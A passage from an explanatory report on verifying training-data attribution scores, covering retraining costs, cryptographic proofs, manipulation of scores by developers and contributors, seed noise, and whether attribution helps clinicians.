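To estimate a score of 0.002 with a typical error no larger than the score, the verifier needs about 1/0.002², or 250,000, retrainings. Even then, about one in six contributors with this score would get a negative estimate. Halving the error would take a million retrainings. The retraining counts assume that outcomes vary as widely as possible, and they fall in proportion to the variance.

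The same set of retraining runs can be used to estimate every contributor's score, since each model includes about half the contributors and is evidence about all of them. Wang and Jia call this maximum sample reuse and prove that the number of retrainings needed to estimate every score accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of contributors. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 50,000 scores to a given accuracy with 95% confidence takes about four times as many retrainings as estimating one.

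An auditor working for all the contributors could therefore split the cost among them. Retraining the small image classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues 250,000 times would take about 1,200 A100-hours. At $3 per hour, that is roughly $3,500, or 7 cents per contributor. Retraining the 67-million-parameter language model of Dai and colleagues as many times would take almost six million H100-hours.

### Pairing runs with and without her data

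A contributor who cares only about her own score can use a more direct comparison. The verifier picks a random subset of the other contributors' data and trains one model on it, then another with her data added, using the same seed. Her score is half the average difference over many such pairs.

Most of the variation due to other people's data cancels within each pair. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* shows that the remaining variation comes only from interactions that involve her data. In the earlier example of three patient records, record 3 always adds 20 points, so one pair gives its exact score of 10. Record 1 adds either 40 points or nothing, depending on whether record 2 is present, so estimating its score takes several pairs.

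Suppose a contributor's effect varies between subsets by about as much as its average size. Then 100 pairs of retrainings, or 200 in total, would estimate her score to within about 10%. For a score of 0.002, the same precision would take 25 million retrainings with unpaired runs.

Real neural networks may not allow such a large saving, because a small change early in training can lead to a very different model. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single weight by one bit before training produced about as much variation in performance as any other source of randomness. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that two CIFAR-10 models trained with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5% of predictions. When two runs shared a seed and one was disturbed, earlier disturbances led to more disagreement.

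Adding a contributor's data changes training from the first batch that contains it. The models trained with and without that data may then differ almost as much as if they had unrelated seeds. Fixing the seed makes each run repeatable but does not remove this sensitivity, which then shows up as irregular interactions between training examples.

If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the standard error to the size of a 0.002 score takes 0.1²/0.002², or 2,500, retrainings, a hundred times fewer than with unpaired runs. But each set of pairs estimates only one contributor's score, so covering all 50,000 contributors would take 125 million retrainings. Pairing makes sense for settling one person's complaint, but unpaired runs are better for checking everyone.

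### Pooling contributors

Contributors can also make their effect easier to measure by acting as a group. If 100 of the 50,000 contributors form a pool, their scores add up to 0.2, and the random errors in their individual estimates partly cancel. The verifier then needs about 2,500 ordinary retrainings to estimate the total with an error no larger than the total itself, instead of the 250,000 needed to do the same for one member.

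Including or excluding the whole pool at once works better still. If the members' effects simply add up, the pool has a score of 0.2, and about 25 retrainings are enough to estimate it with the same accuracy. Erasing the pool's score would raise the prediction error by 0.04, so the developer would use up most of a tolerance of 0.05 on a single pool. Erasing the 100 members' individual scores, with each member's data sampled separately, would add only 0.0004 in total.

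A pool's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores because the records in it interact. For example, three records might describe the same case, so that having any of them adds 40 points and having more than one adds nothing further. Each record makes a difference only when both others are missing, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average effect is 10 points and its score is 5. The three scores add up to 15, but as a unit the records add 40 points and have a score of 20. People with overlapping data may therefore earn more by pooling it, if the contract allows it.

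The members would still have to divide the pool's money by their own rule, such as the number of records each supplied. Testing the pool's score cannot show whether that division is fair. Songwriters already accept a similar arrangement when a royalty society such as STIM collects and distributes money for them.

### Whether the order is right

The contributor in Karchmer and colleagues' opening example also wants to score higher than anyone whose data mattered less, but the paper's theorem does very little to protect this ranking.

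Suppose one contributor's optimal score is higher than another's by Δ. Giving both contributors the average of their two scores removes this lead with the smallest increase in the gap. Each score changes by Δ/2, so the gap rises by 2 × (Δ/2)², or Δ²/2. A tiny further change reverses the order. A gap of at most ε therefore guarantees the order only for pairs whose optimal scores differ by more than √(2ε). For a tolerance of 0.05, that difference is about 0.32, over a hundred times the typical score in the example.

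Suppose that half of the 50,000 contributors deserve 0.003 and the other half deserve 0.001. A developer who gave everyone 0.002 would have a gap of exactly 0.05. A developer who reversed the order of 10,000 chosen pairs would have a gap only slightly above 0.02. In both cases, contributors who deserve three times as much as others would score no higher than those others, and the theorem does not ensure that the verifier would notice.

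Recomputing can establish the order, but only with many more retrainings. Wang and Jia point out that if every estimate is within some distance of the correct value, any two contributors whose values differ by at least twice that distance are ranked correctly. By this rule, separating 0.003 from 0.001 requires every estimate to be within 0.001. With a million retrainings, about 8% of such pairs would still be in the wrong order. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 29 million would be enough to order all of them correctly with 95% confidence.

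If only two contributors disagree about who should rank higher, the verifier can compare them directly. It trains one model with the first contributor's data and another with the second's, keeping everything else the same, and repeats this for many random subsets. This comparison has the same advantage as other paired runs and is as sensitive to small changes in training.

### Exact protection under an agreed formula

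A cryptographic proof like ZK-Value's protects individual scores much better, because changing even one of them makes a check fail. The check has no tolerance that an operator could exploit to take money from chosen contributors. Wang and colleagues calculate that a false proof has less than a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of passing, about one in a quadrillion, as long as the commitments are secure.

Each hospital has to check its own scores because the system hides them from everyone else. A regulator can verify that the calculation was correct but cannot see whether the operator sent a particular hospital the right list of scores. A small hospital without technical staff would need someone it trusts to run the checks.

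The proof also guarantees a hospital only the score that the agreed formula gives it. ZK-Value's formula is partly random, because randomly drawn planes decide which records share a bucket. Averaging over 16 sets of planes reduces the variation to about a quarter of that from one set, but a different draw would still give each hospital a slightly different score, which the operator could prove equally well.

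## Whether the data, the model and the validation set can be trusted

An operator can compute every score exactly as the contract requires and still favour a client, if someone chose the inputs to benefit that client. Suppose a city hospital and a rural hospital sell records to a drug company for $1 million. The city hospital's records raise the model's accuracy by 12 points on city patients and 2 points on rural ones. The rural hospital's records raise it by 2 points on city patients and 12 on rural ones, and the effects add up. If half the validation cases are rural, each hospital adds 7 points and receives $500,000. If only 10% are rural, the city hospital adds 11 points and the rural hospital adds 3, so the rural hospital receives 3/14 of the money, about $214,000. The rural hospital's checks under ZK-Value would all pass, because nobody altered a record, a score or a step of the calculation.

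The uneven validation set may be reasonable, because a company that expects to treat mostly city patients should measure accuracy mostly on them. But a set that someone picked to help the city hospital could look exactly the same.

### What the parties have to fix

Before a check of the scores means anything, the parties have to fix six things:

- **The training data**, so that the developer cannot drop a supplier's files or swap them for others.
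- **The training procedure**, including the settings, the random seed, the order of the data and any later fine-tuning.
- **The resulting model**, so that the scores describe the model customers actually use.
- **The validation set**, or, for the doctor, the exact question whose answer she wants to trace.
- **The formula**, including how it measures performance and treats special cases.
- **The published numbers**, so that everyone sees the same scores.

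Small details of the procedure can determine whether scores can be computed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a test of MAGIC, the method that works backwards through training, on an 86-million-parameter model learning arithmetic. The scores were not finite numbers when one small constant in the training settings was zero. When the constant was one millionth, the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, but when it was one ten-thousandth, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

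Even after everyone agrees to use the Shapley value, analysts can make different choices in calculating it. The value depends on how well models perform when trained on very small groups of records, and some training methods do not work on so little data. An analyst might reasonably treat such groups as if they had no data. In the earlier example of three patient records, each has a Shapley value of 20. If a single record counts as no data, records 1 and 2 fall to 16.7 each and record 3 rises to 26.7. Record 3's share of the money then rises from 33% to 44%, although the full model is the same.

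Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measured this effect on real datasets. On a credit dataset, changing the minimum size a group of records needed to count could move the median person's payout by about five times the average payout. Other defensible choices, such as how heavily to penalize false alarms, also moved payouts. Diehl and Wilson also prove that an operator can find the rule that most favours a chosen group with little more computation than the scores already require. A widely used software package ignores groups of fewer than five records by default, so some analysts may be choosing a minimum size without knowing it.

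The Banzhaf value averages a record's effect over random groups and gives small groups little weight. Compared with the Shapley value, it was much less sensitive to how small groups were treated, but its rankings were about as sensitive to the choice of performance measure.

### What each approach fixes

In this table, "yes" means that nobody can change the item without being noticed. It does not mean that the original choice was fair.

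| | Testing accuracy by retraining | Cryptographic proof | Recomputing the scores | Auditors and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No. Both sides start from a dataset they have already accepted. | Yes, once the suppliers have committed to it. | Only if the outsider has a trustworthy copy. | Mostly. Tests of the training transcript can miss small omissions. |
| Training procedure | Partly. The parties agree on it beforehand and the verifier picks the seeds. | Only if the proof covers training, which ZK-Value's does not. | Yes, if the developer publishes it and the outsider can repeat it exactly. | Yes, for the stretches the auditor repeats. |
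| Resulting model | No. The verifier never examines the model in use. | Only if the proof also covers the answers customers receive. | Yes, if retraining gives the same parameters. | Yes, if a signed digest matches the model in use. |
| Validation set | No. It is part of the agreed output function. | Yes, once the buyer has committed to it. | Only if the outsider has it, but she can also try others. | Partly. The auditor can ask how someone chose it. |
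| Formula | No. Any formula passes if its scores predict well. | Yes. The proof fails for any other formula. | Yes. The outsider applies it herself. | Yes, if the auditor compares the software with the contract. |
| Published numbers | Only in total, and within the tolerance. | Yes, exactly. | Within the error of the method. | For the scores the auditor recomputes. |

Karchmer and colleagues' guarantee applies to models trained on random subsets, so a developer could pass the test and sell access to a different model. Retraining once more, on the full dataset with the published seed, would reveal this if training is exactly repeatable and the verifier can compare the result with the model in use.

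A cryptographic proof gives stronger assurance that the scores were computed from the data, but it cannot fix bad data. Wang and colleagues recognise that a dishonest hospital may craft its records to raise its score. If it does so before committing to them, the proof will confirm the inflated score, because the score was computed correctly from those records.

### How far people have shifted scores

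Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, found that the party training a model can change its influence scores with little loss of accuracy. Using linear classifiers on three image collections, they moved 64%, 74% and 88% of their chosen training examples to the top of the influence ranking while keeping accuracy within 3 percentage points of the unmanipulated model's. They also proved that some examples cannot reach the top, whatever the model's parameters.

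Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* that data contributors can inflate their own scores too. A dishonest contributor's share of the payments rose to between 1.85 and 6.4 times what it would have been had she been honest, although she supplied at most 3.5% of the data and never saw the developer's exact training or validation sets.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one dishonest participant in a jointly trained model can raise its score with little change in accuracy. In their clearest case, the lowest-ranked of ten participants moved up to second place and its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the model's accuracy went from 76.8% to 77.6%. Across nine combinations of data and model, the dishonest participant finished between second and seventh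 place, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 7.1. Where accuracy rose, some of the extra credit may have been deserved. A standard filter for suspicious updates was worse than random guessing at identifying the dishonest participant.

A developer may be able to distort the scores without breaking a rule. In *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), a neutral party computed the scores with authentic data and the model in use. The developer controlled only the further training that companies routinely do after the main run. On a small language model trained on 20 books, this training reduced the authors' share of payments by 62.5% when the neutral party used TRAK, and by 16.7% when it used LoGra, another gradient-based method. Both methods scored the same model, so much of the drop under TRAK probably came from the method rather than from a real loss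 of influence.

The extra training that cut payments most also lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of the authors' texts from 68% to 48%, a loss few companies would accept to save on royalties. A milder version reduced payments by 7–9% and left accuracy at about 61%. Keating and colleagues also had a language model judge which book each output most resembled, and by this measure the outputs reflected their sources better after the extra training than before.

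All four studies used models far smaller than commercial ones, so their percentages may not apply to commercial models. The studies still show that similar accuracy before and after is poor evidence that the scores can be trusted.

### Exposing invented scores with test examples

An operator might invent scores instead of calculating them. For linear models, Yadav and colleagues describe a way to catch this with little computation. The auditor needs the model's parameters and must be allowed to request scores for test examples it chooses, but it does not need the training data.

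The test uses the structure of influence functions. The score of training example i for test example t has the form

score(t, i) = g_t · v_i

The auditor can compute g_t, the gradient of the loss on the test example. The list v_i depends on the training example and the curvature of the loss, which the auditor does not know, but v_i is the same for every test example. Both lists have d entries, one per model parameter. For a linear classifier with two classes, d is roughly the number of features in each record.

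Suppose that d is 2 and that A, B and C are training records. The auditor asks for their scores on three test examples:

| Test example | Gradient | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The third gradient is the sum of the other two, so the third row of scores must also be the sum of the other two. If the operator had invented a score of 9 for record C in that row, the auditor would notice that it should be 4.

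Mathematicians express this through the rank of the score table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others. Genuine scores have a rank of at most 2 here, however many test examples the auditor supplies. The invented 9 raises the rank to 3.

In general, the auditor first asks for the scores of d test examples whose gradients are independent, so none is a combination of the others. These scores determine what the scores must be for every other test example. The auditor then asks about d more examples and compares the answers with the scores the first set predicts. With 30 measurements per record and two classes, this takes about 60 queries. A linear classifier with 2,048 features and ten classes has about 20,000 parameters and would need about 41,000 queries.

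The test catches arbitrary numbers but can miss false scores that are consistent with each other. If the operator doubled every score for record C, the column for C would be 8, 0 and 8, and the third row would still be the sum of the first two. To catch this, the auditor would also need some training records. If it had records A and B, and their gradients were independent, it could work out the curvature from their scores. It could then calculate the correct scores for record C if it were shown that record too.

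For deep networks, d is far too large: the 67-million-parameter language model of Dai and colleagues would require 134 million queries. Operators also approximate the curvature of such models, sometimes with random sampling, so even honestly computed scores may not fit the predictions exactly. The auditor would have to allow some error, which a dishonest operator could exploit. Scores from retraining do not follow this formula.

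The test might still work for methods that compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. An auditor who knew the model and the compression rule could treat the compressed length as d and would need only several thousand queries. But the auditor would learn only whether the scores fit the formula, so scores calculated correctly from a model that someone trained to favour a client would pass.

### Agreeing on the procedure and committing early

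The most direct protection against a model trained to favour someone is to agree on the whole training procedure in advance. Keating and colleagues' results suggest that the agreement must include everything the developer does after the main training run. A developer often has good reasons to change its plans, so the agreement also needs a way to approve changes and to recompute the scores afterwards.

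Diehl and Wilson make similar suggestions for the formula. The parties could choose the performance measure together, record how they chose it, or pick from a regulator's list of acceptable measures. They could also check beforehand how much the choice matters. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) proposes a way to quantify how far data values shift when the performance measure changes. If the shift is small, an operator gains little by picking a convenient performance measure.

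An auditor then has to confirm that the developer followed the procedure. Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs of training, or checking that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, which influence functions assume. The average gradient over the training data is zero at a minimum, and an auditor with the data can check this in one pass. For the linear models in their definition, the loss has only one minimum, so only one set of parameters can pass. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one, so the check is much less informative.

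The order of the commitments matters as well. A sensible sequence would be:

1. The parties agree on the procedure and the formula.
2. The suppliers commit to their data.
3. The buyer or a neutral party commits to the validation set, without having seen the suppliers' data.
4. A public draw determines the random seeds and any random parts of the formula.
5. The developer trains the model and computes the scores.

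This sequence stops a supplier from fitting its data to a known validation set, and stops an operator from trying many seeds and keeping the most convenient one. It cannot prevent informed guesses. In experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues, contributors relied on the training and validation data staying similar from one round of sales to the next, which is likely in any long-running marketplace.

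### A neutral validation set

The buyer knows best what it wants the model to do, but it may have ties to one of the suppliers. If the price depends on how much the data improves the model, the buyer also pays less when the validation set shows little improvement. As a compromise, the buyer could describe the patients it expects to treat, and a neutral party, such as a medical regulator, could draw cases at random from that population.

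Suppose the agreed population in the two-hospital example is half city and half rural. A random draw of 1,000 cases would then usually put the rural hospital's payment within about $22,000 of $500,000, and the buyer could not push it down to $214,000. A larger sample would narrow the range and barely slow ZK-Value's proof.

The neutral party could also keep the validation set secret until training ends. When Yadav and colleagues computed scores with a test set that the dishonest trainer had not seen, the chosen examples tended to lose their very high ranks, though they were more likely to stay within a larger top group. Secrecy therefore helps only partly, and it rules out the single-run Shapley method, which needs the validation data during training.

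### Payment rules that reward gaming less

In their experiments, Wang, Deng and colleagues and Keating and colleagues both used a rule that pays the same amount for each of the highest-scoring training examples and nothing for the rest. Wang, Deng and colleagues used it because small scores are often unreliable. But if only the top 100 examples earn money, an example that moves from 101st to 100th place goes from earning nothing to earning the full amount. Paying in proportion to the scores would remove this jump, but it would also pay people partly for noise. Payments that rise gradually, starting well below the top, might be a reasonable compromise.

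Keating and colleagues describe a developer that saved money whenever credit moved from the authors to data it could use for free. A contract that gave the authors a sum fixed in advance to divide among themselves would remove that saving. However, the developer could still favour one author over another, and the authors would no longer earn more when the model relied more on their work.

Economists and computer scientists have looked for rules under which data suppliers do best by being honest. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) presents a marketplace in which a supplier does best by submitting her data truthfully, however much she has collected, as long as the others are truthful too. This guarantee no longer applies if suppliers collude. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) designs data values that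 are highest on average for truthful submissions. It also notes that under ordinary data values, a supplier can sometimes earn more by discarding data that does not match the validation set.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value exactly and give suppliers no reason to use false names. For example, among the three patient records, records 1 and 2 split 40 points equally. If the owner of record 1 submits a copy under a second name, the copy and the two originals are interchangeable, so each gets 13.3 points. The owner of record 1 then collects 26.7 points instead of 20, and the owner of record 2 drops from 20 to 13.3.

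The paper proposes grouping submissions when there is evidence linking them, and scoring each group as one participant. If the marketplace recognises that both names belong to the same person, she gets 20 again. A marketplace for hospital records can easily tell, because it knows who its suppliers are. One that buys text or pictures from thousands of strangers would need to check identities and search for near-copies before computing any scores.

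## Whether there is a stable true score to check

Even when the data are authentic, the parties have agreed on the inputs and the developer follows the procedure exactly, two calculations can give a contributor different scores if they start from different random numbers, use different methods or measure performance on different patients. A sceptic would say that a check can therefore confirm a score without showing that it should decide a payment or influence a diagnosis. The check might even do harm by leading people to treat one of many possible scores as a fact.

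*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) argues that data values depend so much on routine technical choices that they may be unsuitable for setting prices in data markets.

### Different random seeds

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of one training example can be distinguished from the randomness of training. They trained small image classifiers on 150 images of three handwritten digits and on 500 images from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 consisted of five late checkpoints from each of ten runs.

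For every pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the training image had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call an effect real. The averages were:

| Dataset | Different starting parameters in each run | Same starting parameters, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.33 | 0.025 |
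| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

With a larger network, a vision transformer, the average for the digits worsened from 0.025 to 0.79, even though all runs began from the same parameters.

The test may have overstated the noise. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, but the average here was 0.69. A likely reason is that the runs with and without an image shared their starting parameters, but the test compared every run with every other. Comparing only runs with the same starting parameters might have revealed more effects.

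*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) interprets such results less pessimistically, describing leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy." Removing one example from a large dataset only slightly changes the range of models that training can produce, so it takes many runs to see the change.

Scores from a single training run can depend on details as small as the order of two examples. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, swapped the positions of two images of the digit 1 in the training order and changed nothing else. One image scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

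The problem also affects language models that learn from their own attempts at a task, a form of reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three training runs with identical settings. The behaviour under study emerged in all three, but its measured strength was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. For one of these models, a method for finding the attempts that had taught the behaviour scored 0.62 (0.5 is chance) on one set of generated attempts. On a fresh set from the same model, it scored 0.53, which was indistinguishable from chance.

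Other results are more reassuring. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, trained a small model for making predictions from tables on 5,000 artificial tasks. They compared the scores from repeated runs, both for single tasks and for groups of tasks with the same features, such as missing data. They also removed the highest-scoring 10% of tasks, retrained, and measured how much further performance fell than after removing random tasks:

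| Method | Rank correlation between runs, single tasks | Rank correlation between runs, groups | Extra fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn (gradients from several checkpoints) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

All four methods gave fairly stable rankings, but only influence functions clearly picked out tasks that mattered. When Bouadi and colleagues removed random 5% portions of the tasks, the change in AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.004, so the small gaps for TracIn and TRAK may be due to chance. Removing the tasks with the highest similarity scores did less damage than removing random ones. So a developer who shows that its scores hardly change between runs has not shown that they are accurate.

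### Different methods and validation sets

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that two attribution methods, influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, disagree because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's scores over many runs, and none of the averages correlated with the average effect of retraining.

Preparing the data differently can also change the scores. Naggita and LaChance deleted entries from nine data tables and handled the gaps in 12 common ways, such as filling in the average or dropping the affected column. For a contraception survey with 30% missing data, they compared the Shapley values computed after dropping columns with those computed after filling the gaps by a more elaborate method. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.32, so they agreed on which of two records was worth more about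 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sampling error in the Shapley estimates may explain part of the disagreement.

Shapley values depend even on the scale of the performance measure. Diehl and Wilson show that the mean squared error and its square root lead to different Shapley values, although they always agree on which of two models is better. Leave-one-out scores keep the same order on either scale.

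In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (July 2026), Shen, Yang and Liu reported how KNN-Shapley scores change when only the validation set changes. They added random noise to the measurements in the validation set, as a data owner might do to protect privacy, and recalculated the scores with five neighbours. The scores moved systematically towards zero. Their average fell, their spread narrowed, and fewer training records had positive scores. The shift appeared in simulated data and in real datasets, including one on credit-card defaults.

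The noise changes which training records are nearest to a validation case. If the case lies near the boundary between two classes, a small shift can make records from the other class the nearest, so positive and negative contributions partly cancel. If the case lies far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same but the credit is spread more thinly.

Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change how a fixed payment is divided. But under a contract that pays only for positive scores, a record would earn nothing if its score fell from just above zero to just below it.

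Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread of the scores and the original fraction of positive ones. It worked well by those two measures on six real datasets. However, the correction requires the scores from the clean validation set, and anyone who has those can use them instead. Restoring the overall distribution also does not guarantee that each record regains its original score.

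Choosing different test questions can have a similar effect for language models. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares results from several samples of 2,000 prompts. Depending on the sample, the gap in influence scores between two labelled groups ranged from 0.2 standard deviations in one direction to 1.04 in the other.

### What this variation does to each check

Karchmer and colleagues assume a fixed seed. If every model in their retraining test uses that seed, passing the test shows that the scores are nearly optimal for it. Another seed might have different optimal scores.

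If each subset gets its own random seed, as in the spot-checking protocol, the optimal scores are those that best predict the average outcome over seeds, which is usually a more useful target. Seed noise adds the same amount to both errors on average, so the gap between them stays the same but is harder to measure. In the earlier example of three patient records, noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would raise the error of the optimal scores from 100 to 500 and that of the halved scores from 175 to 575. The verifier would need roughly 450 retrainings to measure the error precisely enough to tell the two sets of scores apart with 95% confidence, and more to estimate the residual.

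A cryptographic proof of a training run certifies the result for only one random seed. Suppose a hospital's share of $1 million varies from 4% to 6% depending on the seed. A system like ZK-DaVal, which proves both the training and the scores, could produce a valid proof for a payment of either $40,000 or $60,000. Even if the seed is drawn publicly, the payment still depends on luck. ZK-Value avoids most of this variation because it trains no model.

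MAGIC's scores correlate highly with the results of retraining, which suggests that accurate scores are possible once everyone has agreed on a training procedure and a question. Most of the variation in scores comes from changing one of these. Changing the validation set, for example, changes the question, and the answers to both questions may be correct.

### When records depend on each other

More computation can reduce seed noise, but it cannot reduce the residual, which comes from interactions between data points.

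Suppose a model recognises a rare disease only if it has learned from two complementary cases. One shows the early signs and the other shows how they develop. With both cases, the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90%. With only one or neither, it gives 50%. The optimal scores are 10 for each case, with a constant of 60:

| Cases in the training set | True outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
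| Neither | 50 | 40 |
| Either one | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 90 | 80 |

These scores predict that removing one case from the full set would lower the outcome by 20 points, but the outcome would fall by 40. They would still pass the retraining test, because no other scores have a lower error.

The problem grows quickly with the number of cases that must occur together. If the model needs all k of them and each is in the training set half the time, the optimal scores explain k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance, which is 67% for two cases, 43% for three, 16% for five and 1% for ten.

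The same formula applies to k copies of one record when any single copy is enough. A patient who moves between hospitals, for instance, may leave nearly identical records at two of them. Suppose that having at least one copy raises the outcome by 40 points. Common rules divide the credit as follows:

| Rule | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 20 each | 4 each |
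| Banzhaf value | 20 each | 0.08 each |
| Credit at the moment of learning | 40 for the first, 0 for the other | 40 for the first, 0 for the others |

The first three rules differ in how much weight they give to groups that contain none of the other copies. Leave-one-out gives these groups no weight. With ten copies, the Shapley value gives them 1/10 of the weight and the Banzhaf value gives them 1/512.

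A reasonable person could defend any of these rules. The buyer loses nothing if one hospital withdraws its copy, which supports a score of zero. The hospitals together provided something worth 40 points, which supports the Shapley value. Paying only for the first copy might be fair if one hospital made the diagnosis and the other merely received the file. Retraining can measure every number in the table precisely, but it cannot show which rule is right.

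A check based on random subsets can also miss the importance of copies. When each of ten copies is included half the time, all ten are missing in only one subset out of 1,024. The verifier would hardly ever see the 40-point drop, so a developer could give all ten owners nothing and easily pass the check.

### What a score says about a diagnosis

The doctor in Karchmer and colleagues' opening example wants to know which training data the model used to reach its conclusions. An attribution score instead measures how the output would change if the developer trained a model on different data.

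Suppose a model has learned from two nearly identical scans that a certain shadow suggests a tumour, and it uses that shadow to assess the doctor's patient. Under leave-one-out, both scans score close to zero, so a verified list of the most influential cases might include neither. The list might instead include a scan that looks nothing like the patient's but changed the course of training. The scores would be correct, but the doctor could easily misread them as the model's reasons.

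To learn what the model computed for this patient, someone has to examine the model itself, for example by switching off parts of it, as in component attribution, or by producing a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that most affect the output. Scores based on random subsets of the training data are even less specific to the doctor's model, because they average over many other models, each trained on only one subset.

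Gradient-based scores may come closer to what an outsider wants. Nguyen and colleagues found that these scores correlate with the effect of one extra training step on an example, which changes the finished model only slightly. The scores could therefore fail a retraining test and still give useful information about the model in use.

Any of these scores could help the doctor find a fault. If the highest-scoring case is obviously mislabeled, she has reason to check the suggestion more carefully.

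### Whether seeing training cases helps clinicians

Some evidence suggests that seeing similar cases helps clinicians diagnose skin lesions. Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) recruited nine clinicians in Zurich, eight of them residents, for *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*. Each diagnosed 100 images of skin lesions. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, now rotated and shown with the six most similar labelled images from a database. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, and the clinicians mistook 53% fewer other lesions for melanoma.

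It is hard to tell how much the clinicians learned from the cases themselves. The labels were a strong hint, since on average across lesion types, about 81% of the six retrieved images had the correct label. No group in the study saw only the computer's suggested diagnosis, which might have helped as much. Gassner and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which users tended, in the long term, to prefer seeing a probability for each diagnosis.

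Evidence from other groups is mixed:

- *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with non-experts who classified tables of personal data and short biographies. Showing them similar examples was the only kind of explanation that improved their overall performance.
- *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical cases.
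- According to the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Several linked example-based explanations to better results, but the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile". They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the Zurich study.

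The Zurich clinicians and the non-experts saw examples chosen for similarity, not for influence on training. If similarity is what helps, the doctor may not need attribution scores. She can judge for herself whether a retrieved case resembles her patient's, without any retraining or proof.

### Averaging over seeds

Defenders of attribution have several replies to the sceptic, the simplest of which is to average the scores over many training runs. With 100 runs, the random variation falls to a tenth of that from a single run. This seems fair to contributors, because nobody earns less through an unlucky seed. But the average describes a contributor's usual effect rather than her effect on the particular model the developer sells. Nobody can afford the extra runs for large models, either.

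An average can also hide differences that matter. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one harmful record always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who trains once will usually gain more by removing the first record, but one who trains 20 models and keeps the best has an 88% chance of gaining the full point by removing the second.

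Panda and colleagues instead score data by how easily one could tell from the results whether the model had trained on it. If the results with and without the data follow bell curves of equal width, the score is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The researchers argue that training takes so many small steps that the bell curves eventually fit, so one number is enough to rank the data.

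They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, after adding 50 biased examples on one subject to its fine-tuning data. When the subject was Joe Biden, the top fifth of their ranking contained over 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Across three seeds, their scores varied 64% less relative to their size.

These scores are better suited to finding harmful data than to setting payments. A record that adds 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.05 would score 2, while one that adds a full point with a standard deviation of 2 would score only 0.5. If payments were proportional to scores, the second record would be paid a quarter as much as the first, even though it adds ten times as much on average.

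### Publishing error ranges

A developer could also publish a range with each score. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) estimates how much each provider's Shapley value would vary if the provider supplied different samples from the same source. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) cites a method for calculating confidence intervals when the data distribution changes.

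Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on a score only when the effect is large compared with the noise. Such scores were rare, though most of their experiments had some. To follow this advice, a system for doctors could show only cases whose influence persists across seeds, and report when no case stands out. A contract could pay two contributors the same amount if their score ranges overlap widely.

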